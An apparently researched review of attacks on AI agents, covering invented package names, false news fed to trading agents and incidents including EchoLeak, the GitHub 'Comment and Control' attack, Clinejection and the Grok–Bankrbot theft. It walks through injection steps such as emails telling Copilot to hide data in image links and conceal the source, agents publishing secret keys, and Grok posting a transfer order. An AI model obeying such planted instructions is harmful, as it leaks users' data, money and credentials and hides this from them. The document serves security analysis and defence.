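An attacker wants names that models invent often. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up about 42% of all mentions of invented names, though the libraries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these 104. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and only one of those registrations is known to have carried malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the libraries removed it.

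Smaller models invent package names more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 39% of the packages named by a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters did not exist. The wording of the request also matters. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that they invented packages in response to 0% to 10% of routine requests but 40% to 73% of requests designed to bait them. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models complied when a user asked for help with a package that didn't exist. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

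These studies mostly tested models that answer from memory. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right one, so its mistakes may do less harm. But if an attacker has already registered the package's name, the agent gets no error.

An attacker can also choose the package name instead of waiting for a model to invent one. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) planted text in rule files to push agents towards made-up packages. In a test with DeepSeek V4 Flash and five packages, the attack succeeded 74% to 83% of the time by one of the study's two measures. Models invent packages on their own far less often, but this attack requires a way to change the project's rule file.

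### What the 85% figure measures

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) reviewed 78 studies in January 2026. They report that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences. This figure is not the chance that an attacker can make a programming agent write bad code.

The review includes no new experiments. Its figures for adaptive attacks come mainly from Nasr and colleagues, who tested tools meant to detect or block prompt injections. The review's table lists six of these tools, and adaptive attacks got past them 78% to 93% of the time. The rates average 86%, although two of the six are below 85%.

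A second "85%+" in the review comes from a different benchmark and means that more than 85% of attacks compromised at least one platform. An attack that worked on one platform and failed on all the others would still count as a success. The review's totals are also inconsistent, with 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction.

Neither figure measures flaws in code. An injection that gets past a filter produces a flaw only if it also changes what the agent writes. In tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, malicious project files reached the agent every time but had almost no measurable effect. Misleading variable names and flawed examples contain no instructions for such a filter to find. The 85% figure is relevant to attacks that rely on planted instructions, such as those in rule files. For these attacks, it suggests that a filter alone would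 not stop an attacker who can keep adjusting the text.

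## Experiments with false news and trading agents

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a false message on the Associated Press's Twitter account reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Hackers had taken over the account, an attack Wang and Saxena attribute to the Syrian Electronic Army. US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes (KQED, 2013). The news agency issued a correction at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013), and prices recovered.

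The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value on paper. International Business Times traced this figure to a 0.93% fall in companies worth about $14.6 trillion. Investors who sold during the dip lost real money to those who bought from them. Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automated trading for the sudden fall and rebound, but this was an opinion rather than a measurement.

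The hackers needed a trusted news agency's account. Two 2026 papers test whether an attacker could succeed with much less now that AI agents read the news and place orders themselves.

### Trading agents for ordinary investors

In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account. The agent can read the account's balance, holdings and past orders, and buy and sell shares on its own, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Quartz (2026) adds that agents can scan analysts' notes and trade without the customer triggering each order. The main safeguard is that an agent can use only the money in its own account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Wang and Saxena list similar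 services from Interactive Brokers and Public.com.

Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by late September. The company also introduced agents in its own app that ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. For $8 a month, an add-on gives these agents a summary of social media posts about thousands of stocks, and outsiders can write such posts.

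On an earnings call in October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said these accounts held more than $250 million in assets, according to a Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That averages about $1,700 per account, or less if many customers joined in October.

### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* could post only from a public account, had no money in the market, and didn't know which model or instructions the agent used.

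The agent was 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. For each decision, it received a stock's price, some technical indicators (statistics that traders calculate from past prices), its own holdings and cash, and a passage of news. Its instructions were to follow the price trend. It replied with buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. Wang and Saxena chose a cheap, fast model because they expect small investors to use one, since news loses its trading value within minutes. That is a guess, though, and Robinhood's app offers models from several leading laboratories.

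The experiments covered 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. Wang and Saxena first recorded what the agent decided with ordinary news. They then added one item from the attacker and counted any change in the trade as a success. They repeated the runs without the attacker's item 150 times, and the decision never changed, so random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain the results.

| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
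|---|---|
| A specific false event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| **All injected instructions** | **13.8%** |

Two of the false events, each described in about 30 words, changed the decision for every stock in all ten runs.

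The comparison between false information and injected instructions isn't entirely fair. A quarter of the instruction attacks were attempts to misuse the agent's tools, but this agent had none. Without those attacks, the rate for instructions rises to 16.2%. At least one item in the "one-sided evidence" group also contained an instruction about which evidence to consider. But these problems are too small to explain the gap. A false arrest report looks like the news the agent was waiting for, whereas a command to abandon its trading rules has nothing to do with its job.

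Counting any changed decision as a success raises the success rate only a little. In a separate test with 22 types of false event, the decision changed in 543 of 990 runs (55%), and in 474 of those it changed in the direction the attacker intended (48% of all runs).

In that test, false reports about regulators succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 26% for vague stories about momentum or collapse. Good news worked better than bad. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while one of weak earnings changed 22%. The agent usually owned none of the stock, so good news could make it buy, but it often had nothing to sell in response to bad news.

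### What the agent responded to

The attack's success depended on what the agent already planned to do. With ordinary news, it planned to hold ten stocks and buy the other five. False technical indicators changed 91% of the decisions to hold but only 12% of the decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena wrote these indicators to look like a signal to buy, so an agent that was already buying had little to change, and the low rate doesn't show that it was good at spotting them. False events changed 69% of the decisions to hold and 100% of the decisions to buy. The two groups contain different companies, which may explain some of the difference.

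On five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent had instructions to trade aggressively and 28% of the time when it had instructions to be conservative.

Wang and Saxena claim that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to what a report says happened. When they removed the named source or the urgent wording from a false report of an arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. But they tested only one story about one company, with five runs of each version. The model's answers barely vary between runs, so five runs provide little more evidence than one. The result shows that wording *can* decide the outcome, but not how often. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of AI forecasters in which the claimed publisher of a false article made no difference.

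Genuine breaking news also has named sources and urgent wording, so a filter that removed reports with these features would remove true ones too. The underlying problem is that a true report and a false one can be identical.

An attacker can't simply reuse one post for every company, because a false story worked only 7% of the time when it named a different company from the one the agent was considering. Wang and Saxena also tried surrounding a false story with up to 240 other headlines, and it still succeeded every time on the three stocks they tested. None of those headlines contradicted the story, though. In 2013 a denial came within minutes, and nobody has tested how this agent would respond to one.

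### Larger models and teams of agents

Larger models resisted only some of the attacks. When Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on five stocks, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers.

The false indicators never misled GPT-4o, which could see real indicators that conflicted with them. But nothing in its context conflicted with a false report of an arrest, and false reports of specific events still worked 93% of the time. Against GPT-5, those reports worked 43% of the time, but the false indicators worked 60% of the time. With only five stocks, one or two unusual ones could produce differences like these. None of these models is among the strongest available today.

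The way researchers present an attack can also make a model look safer than it is. Most of the experiments put the false item at the end of the news, labelled as adversarial. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but 46% of the same items changed its decision when Wang and Saxena put them at the top of the news as ordinary headlines. Across four models from three companies, the rate for unlabelled items was 46% to 72%. These were 12 of the most effective stories, so the average false story would change fewer decisions.

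Wang and Saxena then replaced the single agent with small teams. They tested one attack of each type on eight stocks:

- In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time.
- In a "star", three analysts with different specialities reported to an aggregator, which wrote a summary for the trader. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time.
- In a debate, three analysts discussed the stock for two rounds before the trader decided. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time, almost the same as the 75% for a single agent.

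The aggregator weighed the false story against the other analysts' reports, so the trader received a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts persuaded each other to agree, and the trader then saw the same view from all three.

The star's 9% attack success rate is promising, but Wang and Saxena didn't check whether the star would act on a *true* report of an arrest. A team that ignores all surprising news would also have a low rate, and there would be little point in having it read the news. On ordinary days, the star traded as often as the single agent, but each of them traded only one of the eight stocks.

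### Poisoned news in a larger trading team

Na, Wang and colleagues (*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, 2026) attacked a more elaborate team of agents modelled on a trading firm. Analysts read the news, social media, company accounts and prices. Two researchers then argue for and against buying, a trader proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. They ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it.

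The researchers ran the tests on bitcoin and the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla over 61 trading days in early 2026. All 61 days fell after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have learned what prices did next. This gave 305 asset-days, with one decision for each.

The researchers planted false news by replacing 10% of the articles that reached the news analyst with invented ones. They injected instructions by adding hidden text to 10% of the posts that reached the social media analyst. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the team's decision to the one the attacker wanted, so the researchers excluded days when the team would have made that decision anyway.

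| Attack | Attacker wants a sale (225 asset-days) | Attacker wants a purchase (183 asset-days) |
|---|---|---|
| False news | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Injected posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |

Injected posts did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.052 for sales and 0.25 for purchases). Raising the share of false articles to 80% increased the attacker's success rate for purchases only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

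Some of these successes may not be due to the attack. When Na and colleagues repeated a sample of their attacked runs, the success rates differed by about four percentage points on average between repeats. They don't report repeats of the clean runs, so it isn't clear how often the team of agents would have changed its decision without an attack.

An attacker with internal access to the system did far better. Text instructing the risk manager to suspend its usual rules worked on more than 95% of asset-days, whatever the other agents had concluded. This attacker has much more access than someone who can only post online, but the result shows how much depends on the agent that makes the final decision.

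Na and colleagues also compared ways of organising three analysts. When the analysts voted, false news meant to trigger a sale succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 44.2% for false news meant to trigger a purchase. On many days, one of the honest analysts already favoured buying, so a single misled analyst gave buying a majority.

In another arrangement, one agent combined the three reports and made the decision, much as in Wang and Saxena's star layout. False news succeeded 5.6% of the time for sales and 23.6% for purchases. With Alibaba's Qwen3 model in place of GPT-4.1, the rates were 16.7% and 66.7%, although the 66.7% figure is based on only 45 asset-days. The star layout alone therefore can't explain the low rate in Wang and Saxena's test.

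### Changed decisions and lost money

A changed decision often cost the investor nothing. Na and colleagues simulated a portfolio that started with $100,000 and either held one asset or stayed in cash. They replaced one day's decision with the one the attack had produced and compared the final values. For both false news and injected posts, the median effect of a successful attack was $0. An order to sell when the portfolio is already in cash, or to buy when it is already fully invested, has no effect.

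Injected posts caused an average loss of $30 per attempt, but false news produced an average gain of $4. The attack on the risk manager nearly always succeeded and cost an average of $43.

Repeated attacks did more damage. Without an attack, the team of voting analysts beat buying and holding each asset by 12.3 percentage points. Under sustained false news that favoured buying, that advantage shrank to 0.3 points. The three other arrangements lost 3 to 5 points under the same attack. The simulation leaves out trading fees and the difference between an order's expected and actual price, so real losses could differ.

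Wang and Saxena also simulated sustained attacks, using accounts with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. False good news left the investor $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one of the six stocks rose sharply. False bad news left the investor $309 worse off. In both cases, the attacker chose the direction of the trades, but the market determined whether they made money. The investors who gained had still taken a risk they hadn't chosen, and their largest loss along the way was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average.

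### Why the two papers rank the attacks differently

Wang and Saxena found that false information worked about four times as often as injected instructions, but Na and colleagues found that injected instructions worked at least as well as false news. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The definition of success is probably a minor factor. Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the attacker's chosen action, while Wang and Saxena counted any change. But in Wang and Saxena's test of false events, the stricter definition would have lowered the rate only from 55% to 48%, still far above 22%.

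Where the text entered matters more. Wang and Saxena gave both kinds of text directly to the agent that made the decision. In the other experiment, false news went to one analyst and injected posts to a different one, so the comparison is partly between two analysts and two sources of information. Each analyst's output then passed through several other agents, which could weaken the attack before the final decision. The invented articles also kept the sentiment scores of the real articles they replaced, so a very positive article could have a middling score.

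The instructions also differed. Many of Wang and Saxena's tried to override the agent's role or rules. Na and colleagues instead told the analyst which evidence to stress and what to recommend, which is close to what an analyst does anyway. This may be the main reason their injections did comparatively well. The models differed too, and GPT-4.1 may follow instructions more readily than GPT-4o-mini.

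Neither ranking should therefore be treated as a general rule. A fair test would use one agent and one source, give both attacks the same goal, and write the instructions as carefully as the false news. Both papers do show that false news alone can change trades.

Other studies gave the attacker different abilities. According to Wang and Saxena, Rizvani and colleagues altered a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text that a human reader wouldn't notice, which lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. AutoRedTrader rewrites false stories in response to the agent's behaviour and succeeded 26.67% of the time on bitcoin data. That rate is lower than Wang and Saxena's 62%, even though AutoRedTrader can learn from the agent, but the two studies used different agents and tests.

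TradeTrap interferes with components inside the trading system, so it offers little evidence about an outsider who can only post on social media. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* comes closer to that case by feeding a limited number of harmless-looking social media posts to one analyst in a team. It finds that a well-chosen team structure can reduce their effect. This agrees with the results for the star structure and with the finding by Na and colleagues that structure helps in some conditions and fails in others.

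### From fooled agents to a moved market

These experiments don't show that feeding agents false news could cause another market fall like the one in 2013, because both papers replayed historical prices, which didn't react to the agents' orders. Wang and Saxena argue that the danger grows with the number of agents, because thousands may read the same post, run on similar models and trade in the same direction at once. In their simulation, each successful attack made an agent place about $16,000 in orders, or 80% of the $20,000 available to it, so *N* agents would place about *N* × $16,000.

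Real accounts seem to be much smaller. Suppose an attacker wants agents to buy a stock. The value of their orders is

*F* = *N* × *r* × *s* × *q*

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* the share that read the post while considering that stock, *s* the share of those that it fools, and *q* the average order. Take Robinhood's 150,000 accounts, and assume that 10% read the post, that it fools 62% of them, and that each spends 80% of an average $1,700 account:

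*F* = 150,000 × 0.10 × 0.62 × $1,360 ≈ $12.6 million

What this does to the price depends on the stock's turnover, the value of the shares that change hands in a day. A rule of thumb in finance is that an order moves the price by roughly

daily volatility × √(order / daily turnover)

where daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price change. Here are two invented companies:

| | Large company | Small company |
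|---|---|---|
| Daily turnover | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Daily volatility | 2% | 5% |
| Agents' orders as a share of turnover | 0.13% | 63% |
| Estimated price change | 0.07% | 4% |

The large company's investors wouldn't notice the price change. About $26 million of its shares normally trade each minute, so the agents' orders equal half a minute of trading. Even if all 150,000 agents read the post, the estimated change would be about 0.2%. To move the price by 1%, the accounts would need to hold about 20 times as much money. For the small company, the orders equal about four hours of normal trading, and a 4% change would be easy to see.

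Most of the assumptions favour the attacker. The 10% is invented, and the true share could be far lower for a small company that few customers follow. The example also assumes that every account is entirely in cash, that no owner has to approve the trade, and that all the agents act at about the same time. An agent that checks the market every morning would not read an afternoon post until the next day, when it might also find a denial.

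Other assumptions make the effect look too small. The example leaves out agents at other brokers and traders who buy simply because a price is rising. The rule of thumb also works best for orders spread over hours, and a sudden burst of orders could move the price further.

Perhaps the weakest assumption is that agents react alike. Wang and Saxena support it by showing that the same false stories fooled four models from three companies. But all four models had the same trading instructions, and real customers write their own. A Robinhood executive told Bloomberg that some customers test ideas while others rebalance their portfolios, and an agent that only rebalances may never read the news. Agents would react more alike if many customers copied a popular strategy or subscribed to the same summary of social media.

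A sudden fall in price would be harder to cause than a rise, because agents can only sell shares they own, unless their accounts let them bet on falling prices. The experiments provide little evidence about falls. When Wang and Saxena gave their agent shares at the start, it decided to sell them even without an attack, so the test could not show whether false news would cause a sale.

An attacker who only posts also earns nothing from the resulting trades. To profit, they would have to buy the small company's shares beforehand and sell them to the agents at the higher price. This is an old fraud called "pump and dump", with agents in place of gullible investors. The Information points out that honest trading firms, which pay brokers for the right to carry out customers' orders, might also find agents' orders attractive if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate.

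### Known cases and existing rules

Neither paper reports a confirmed case in which someone moved a market by planting false news for AI agents. Na and colleagues cite two real losses, but both were transfers of cryptocurrency that did not depend on moving a share price, as was the theft through the chatbots Grok and Bankrbot. In one, an agent accidentally sent about $442,000 to a stranger. In the other, an attacker got into an agent's control panel and made it send away about $100,000.

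A real attack might be hard to recognise. The owner of a fooled agent would see that it had read some news and traded on it, as it was supposed to. Market investigators would see genuine orders from many unconnected customers. Surveillance for market manipulation is often designed to detect orders that a trader never meant to carry out, or trades between accounts with the same owner, and this attack would involve neither. The clearest evidence would be the false post and any trades its author made beforehand.

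According to Wang and Saxena, who cite guidance from American and French authorities, regulators already treat the use of false posts to move prices as market manipulation, so no new offence is needed to cover the author of such a post. How to supervise the agents is less settled. After the 2013 tweet, Daniel Gallagher, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that the agency wanted to understand such a large swing, even though it was short. In June 2026, a month after Robinhood's launch, American lawmakers pressed the same agency to explain how it would oversee AI agents that trade.

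## Demonstrations and real attacks on agents in use

Demonstrations by researchers show that someone could misuse a product, while incidents show actual misuse and the harm it did to victims. Researchers usually attack accounts they control and often wait for a fix before publishing, so they can explain an attack in detail without any evidence that a criminal has used it. After an incident, the attacker may have deleted evidence, and much of what remains comes from companies with a reputation to protect. Neither demonstrations nor incidents show how common attacks are, which requires measurements such as scans of the web for hostile text.

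Some reports fall between demonstrations and real attacks. In June 2026 the security firm Tenet tested an attack that used fake bug reports and Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test package. The agents followed an outsider's instructions, but only as part of a controlled test by a researcher.

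### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract some of that information by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack, drawing on Aim's account. It had four stages:

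1. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to a person. It got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
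4. The employee's app tried to load the image, which sent the address and the details in it to the attacker's server.

Two more safeguards should have prevented the last stage. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The app loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside pages on request.

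The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal the source of the problem.

Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it in May with a change to its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known theft of data from a working product by prompt injection, but the only known leaks occurred in Aim's own tests.

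Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores describe how much damage an attacker could do and how easily, not whether anyone has tried to exploit the flaw.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none, because a victim would probably not have complained about a broken image, and outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's own search of its records. A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a victim's employer to notice. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that users could connect to Gmail. An attacker could hide text in an email instructing the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request came from the service's own servers,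 so an employer that monitored its staff's computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack on three agents that work on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and discuss code. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent (not Microsoft 365 Copilot). All three read text that outsiders can write, such as comments, bug reports and the titles of proposed changes, and could run commands on a machine that held secret keys.

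In the text, the attacker told the agent to find the keys and publish them on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. The Gemini agent posted its key in a public discussion, according to Guan's post as reproduced by ThreatCluster. The attacks on the Claude and Gemini agents started automatically when the attacker's text appeared, but an employee first had to assign the attacker's bug report to GitHub's agent. Guan got past three further protections that GitHub had added, which filtered the agent's environment, scanned for secrets and restricted network access.

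The companies confirmed the findings but disagreed about what to do, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*:

- **Anthropic** rated the flaw critical, paid the researchers $100 and blocked one of the commands the agent could run.
- **Google** paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions.
- **GitHub** paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of the design.

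Guan argues that neither change removes the cause, because the agents still read strangers' text on a machine where they can run commands and reach secrets. Guan describes the design fairly but didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so the claim that the attack still works against it "in principle" is a judgement rather than a test result.

Also, only some of the projects that use these agents are at risk. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that, by default, GitHub withholds secrets from some of the jobs that an outsider's proposed change can start. GitHub designed this protection for ordinary malicious code, but it works equally well against a misled agent if a project keeps the default.

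### Two findings from July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July. One of them needed no hostile text. It targeted Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can read pages and act in accounts where the user is already logged in. The security firm Manifold Security found that another extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

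Anthropic had already limited other extensions to a fixed set of nine tasks after an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, let them send Claude any request. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that this fix restricted what extensions could request but not who could make the requests. Claude for Chrome was supposed to start one of the nine tasks when the user clicked on it, but it didn't check whether the click was real, and another extension could fake one with six lines of code.

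Manifold reported this on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and later closed it as resolved, but Manifold found the same flaw in the version available in July, eight releases later. The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension with access to the claude.ai website. In the default mode, Claude still asks for approval before it carries out the task (The Hacker News, 2026). In the "Act without asking" mode, it reads the data silently.

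On 8 July, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack called "Friendly Fire" that exploits an agent's security check. A user downloads an unfamiliar code library and asks an agent to look for security problems. The library's documentation recommends running a checking script, which starts a hidden program on the user's machine. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that the attack succeeded against Claude Code with three Claude models and against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The same text worked on all four models, according to OpenMatter's *Industry Updates*. The agents had to be in a mode that approves their own commands, so this too demonstrated what happens when nobody checks each step. But people who want an agent to examine thousands of files have a strong reason to choose that mode.

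### How an attacker reached Cline's users

Cline is an open-source programming agent whose developers track bug reports and requests as issues on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, they added another agent, which ran on Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and this agent could run commands on its host machine.

The sorting agent had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline. But GitHub keeps a cache, a store of files that automatic jobs reuse to save time, and the sorting agent's job shared one with the job that built Cline's nightly test release. The nightly job did have publishing credentials. An attack could therefore go through these stages:

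1. An issue title gets the sorting agent to install the attacker's code.
2. That code replaces files in the shared cache.
3. The nightly job loads the files and runs the attacker's code.
4. The code copies the publishing credentials and sends them to the attacker.
5. The attacker publishes an altered release.

The credentials for test releases also worked for ordinary releases, so keeping the two kinds of release separate gave no protection.

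The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw and gives a detailed account in *Clinejection* (2026). Together with Cline's post-mortem and an independent reconstruction by Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, it provides this timeline:

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately. Cline does not respond to this report or to several later messages. |
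| 2 January | Khan tests the attack on a separate copy of Cline's project, which is open to the public. |
| 28 January | An account called "glthub-actions" opens an issue with a hostile title on Cline's real project and closes it about five minutes later. |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release job fails several times in a way that suggests tampering with the cache. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the sorting agent and begins replacing its credentials. |
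| 10 February | Someone anonymously tells Khan that they hold working credentials for Cline. Khan passes this on. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials. |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm. |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 | Cline releases a clean version and marks the altered one as deprecated. |

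Cline had deleted the wrong npm token while replacing the credentials, leaving the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

Apart from the version number, the altered release differed from the previous one only by an added command that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Microsoft also noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Fewer than 4,000 people may have downloaded the release, because one developer or automatic system can download a package repeatedly.

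The attacker didn't have to attract anybody. Cline's program had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), and at that rate eight hours would bring in

90,000 × 8/168 ≈ 4,300 downloads

so the normal flow of users explains nearly all of the total. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but people could go on installing it for most of the day.

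### What is certain about the Cline case

Khan and Cline describe the flaw in the same way. Cline also compared the altered package with the previous release file by file and identified the token used to publish the altered version.

It is less certain how the attacker got that token. Cline's post-mortem explains how someone could have reached the credentials through the sorting agent, then describes the release of 17 February. Khan thought someone had tampered with the cache but wrote that it was unclear whether they had come in through the sorting agent. Bargury found the hostile title of 28 January in a public archive of GitHub activity, which proves that somebody tried this route. None of the three accounts includes a record of the agent obeying that title. The agent probably did, since it obeyed every time in Khan's tests and the signs of tampering appeared within days.

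Bargury infers with high confidence that the owner of the "glthub-actions" account was behind both the theft and the release. The archive ties that account to the hostile issue, but the release came three weeks later through a stolen token. Bargury also thinks the person was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for recognition or payment. The account had just tested a different project that invited such attempts, and OpenClaw is not malware. Both facts fit the theory, but installing software on strangers' machines without permission goes well beyond normal bug hunting.

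The hostile title closely resembled ones Khan had used on the test copy, which Khan confirmed had been public. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably learned the method there, nearly two weeks before Khan's article. If so, the public test exposed the flaw while Cline was ignoring the private report.

Cline calls the impact on users low and says that nobody gained access to their data. This is a reasonable description of what happened, but whoever added the command to install OpenClaw could have added one to steal passwords instead. Cline's extension for code editors, which had passed five million installations, was not compromised because the company had replaced the extension's credentials correctly on 9 February. If someone stole them in late January, they worked for more than a week before that.

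### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Bankrbot is an agent that trades cryptocurrency on orders posted to X. It automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an X account and had received a wallet this way. Bankr's founder says nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

On 4 May 2026 an attacker gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which unlocked all of Bankrbot's transfer functions. The attacker then sent Grok a message that led it to post a transfer order addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot carried out the order, sending 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to the attacker, who soon sold them.

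The order came from the account that controlled the wallet, so it would have passed a check on the sender's identity. Grok was the confused deputy. It had authority over the money because another company had attached a wallet to its account, and it treated the attacker's message as an ordinary request for help with some text. Bankrbot then treated Grok's answer as a command. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored posts from Grok to prevent this kind of chain, but its developers left out that rule when they rewrote the program. They have since restored a stricter version of the rule and given users a setting that blocks any action triggered by a reply on X.

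Estimates of the loss vary:

| Source | Value of the 3 billion DRB |
|---|---|
| BeInCrypto, general figure | about $150,000 |
| BeInCrypto, at the time of the transfer | nearly $174,000 |
| OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* | $150,000 to $200,000, or $155,000 to $180,000 |
| AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) | about $200,000 |

The OECD page gives both ranges in an AI-written summary. Each unit of DRB was worth about six thousandths of a cent, and a change of one thousandth of a cent would alter the total by $30,000. The sources may have used prices from different times.

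About 80% of the money was returned. The remaining $30,000 to $40,000, on these estimates, was still in dispute when BeInCrypto published its report. A group from the DRB community rejected the suggestion that the exploit was harmless, and said the attacker offered to return the money only after people had found out the attacker's personal details.

The public record of cryptocurrency transfers leaves little doubt about how much was sent or where it went. The conversation is harder to establish because the attacker's message and X profile soon disappeared. Most retellings say that the message was in Morse code and that Grok translated it, but the AI Incident Database qualifies this with "reportedly", and BeInCrypto describes only a "coded reply". Bankr has confirmed that a prompt injection caused Grok to issue the order, so that explanation holds even if the Morse code detail is wrong. But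 without the original message, nobody can test whether a plain request would have worked.

### Amazon Q, Nx and a file meant for Codex

An attacker can target an AI tool's users without misleading an agent, though news reports sometimes group all attacks on AI tools together. Of two well-known cases from 2025, only one involved misleading an agent.

In July 2025 an official release of Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, included an attacker's instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The security firm Koi called this a near miss, and Amazon reported no damage to customers' resources. The attacker clearly meant to use agents as attack tools, but no agent is confirmed to have carried out the instruction.

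The next month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Their code searched victims' computers for credentials and tried to get AI programming agents already on those computers to help. An agent that complied was co-opted into working for the attackers on its owner's machine. But the attackers' code was already running there and could search the files without an agent, so removing the agents would have made the theft less convenient but would not have prevented it.

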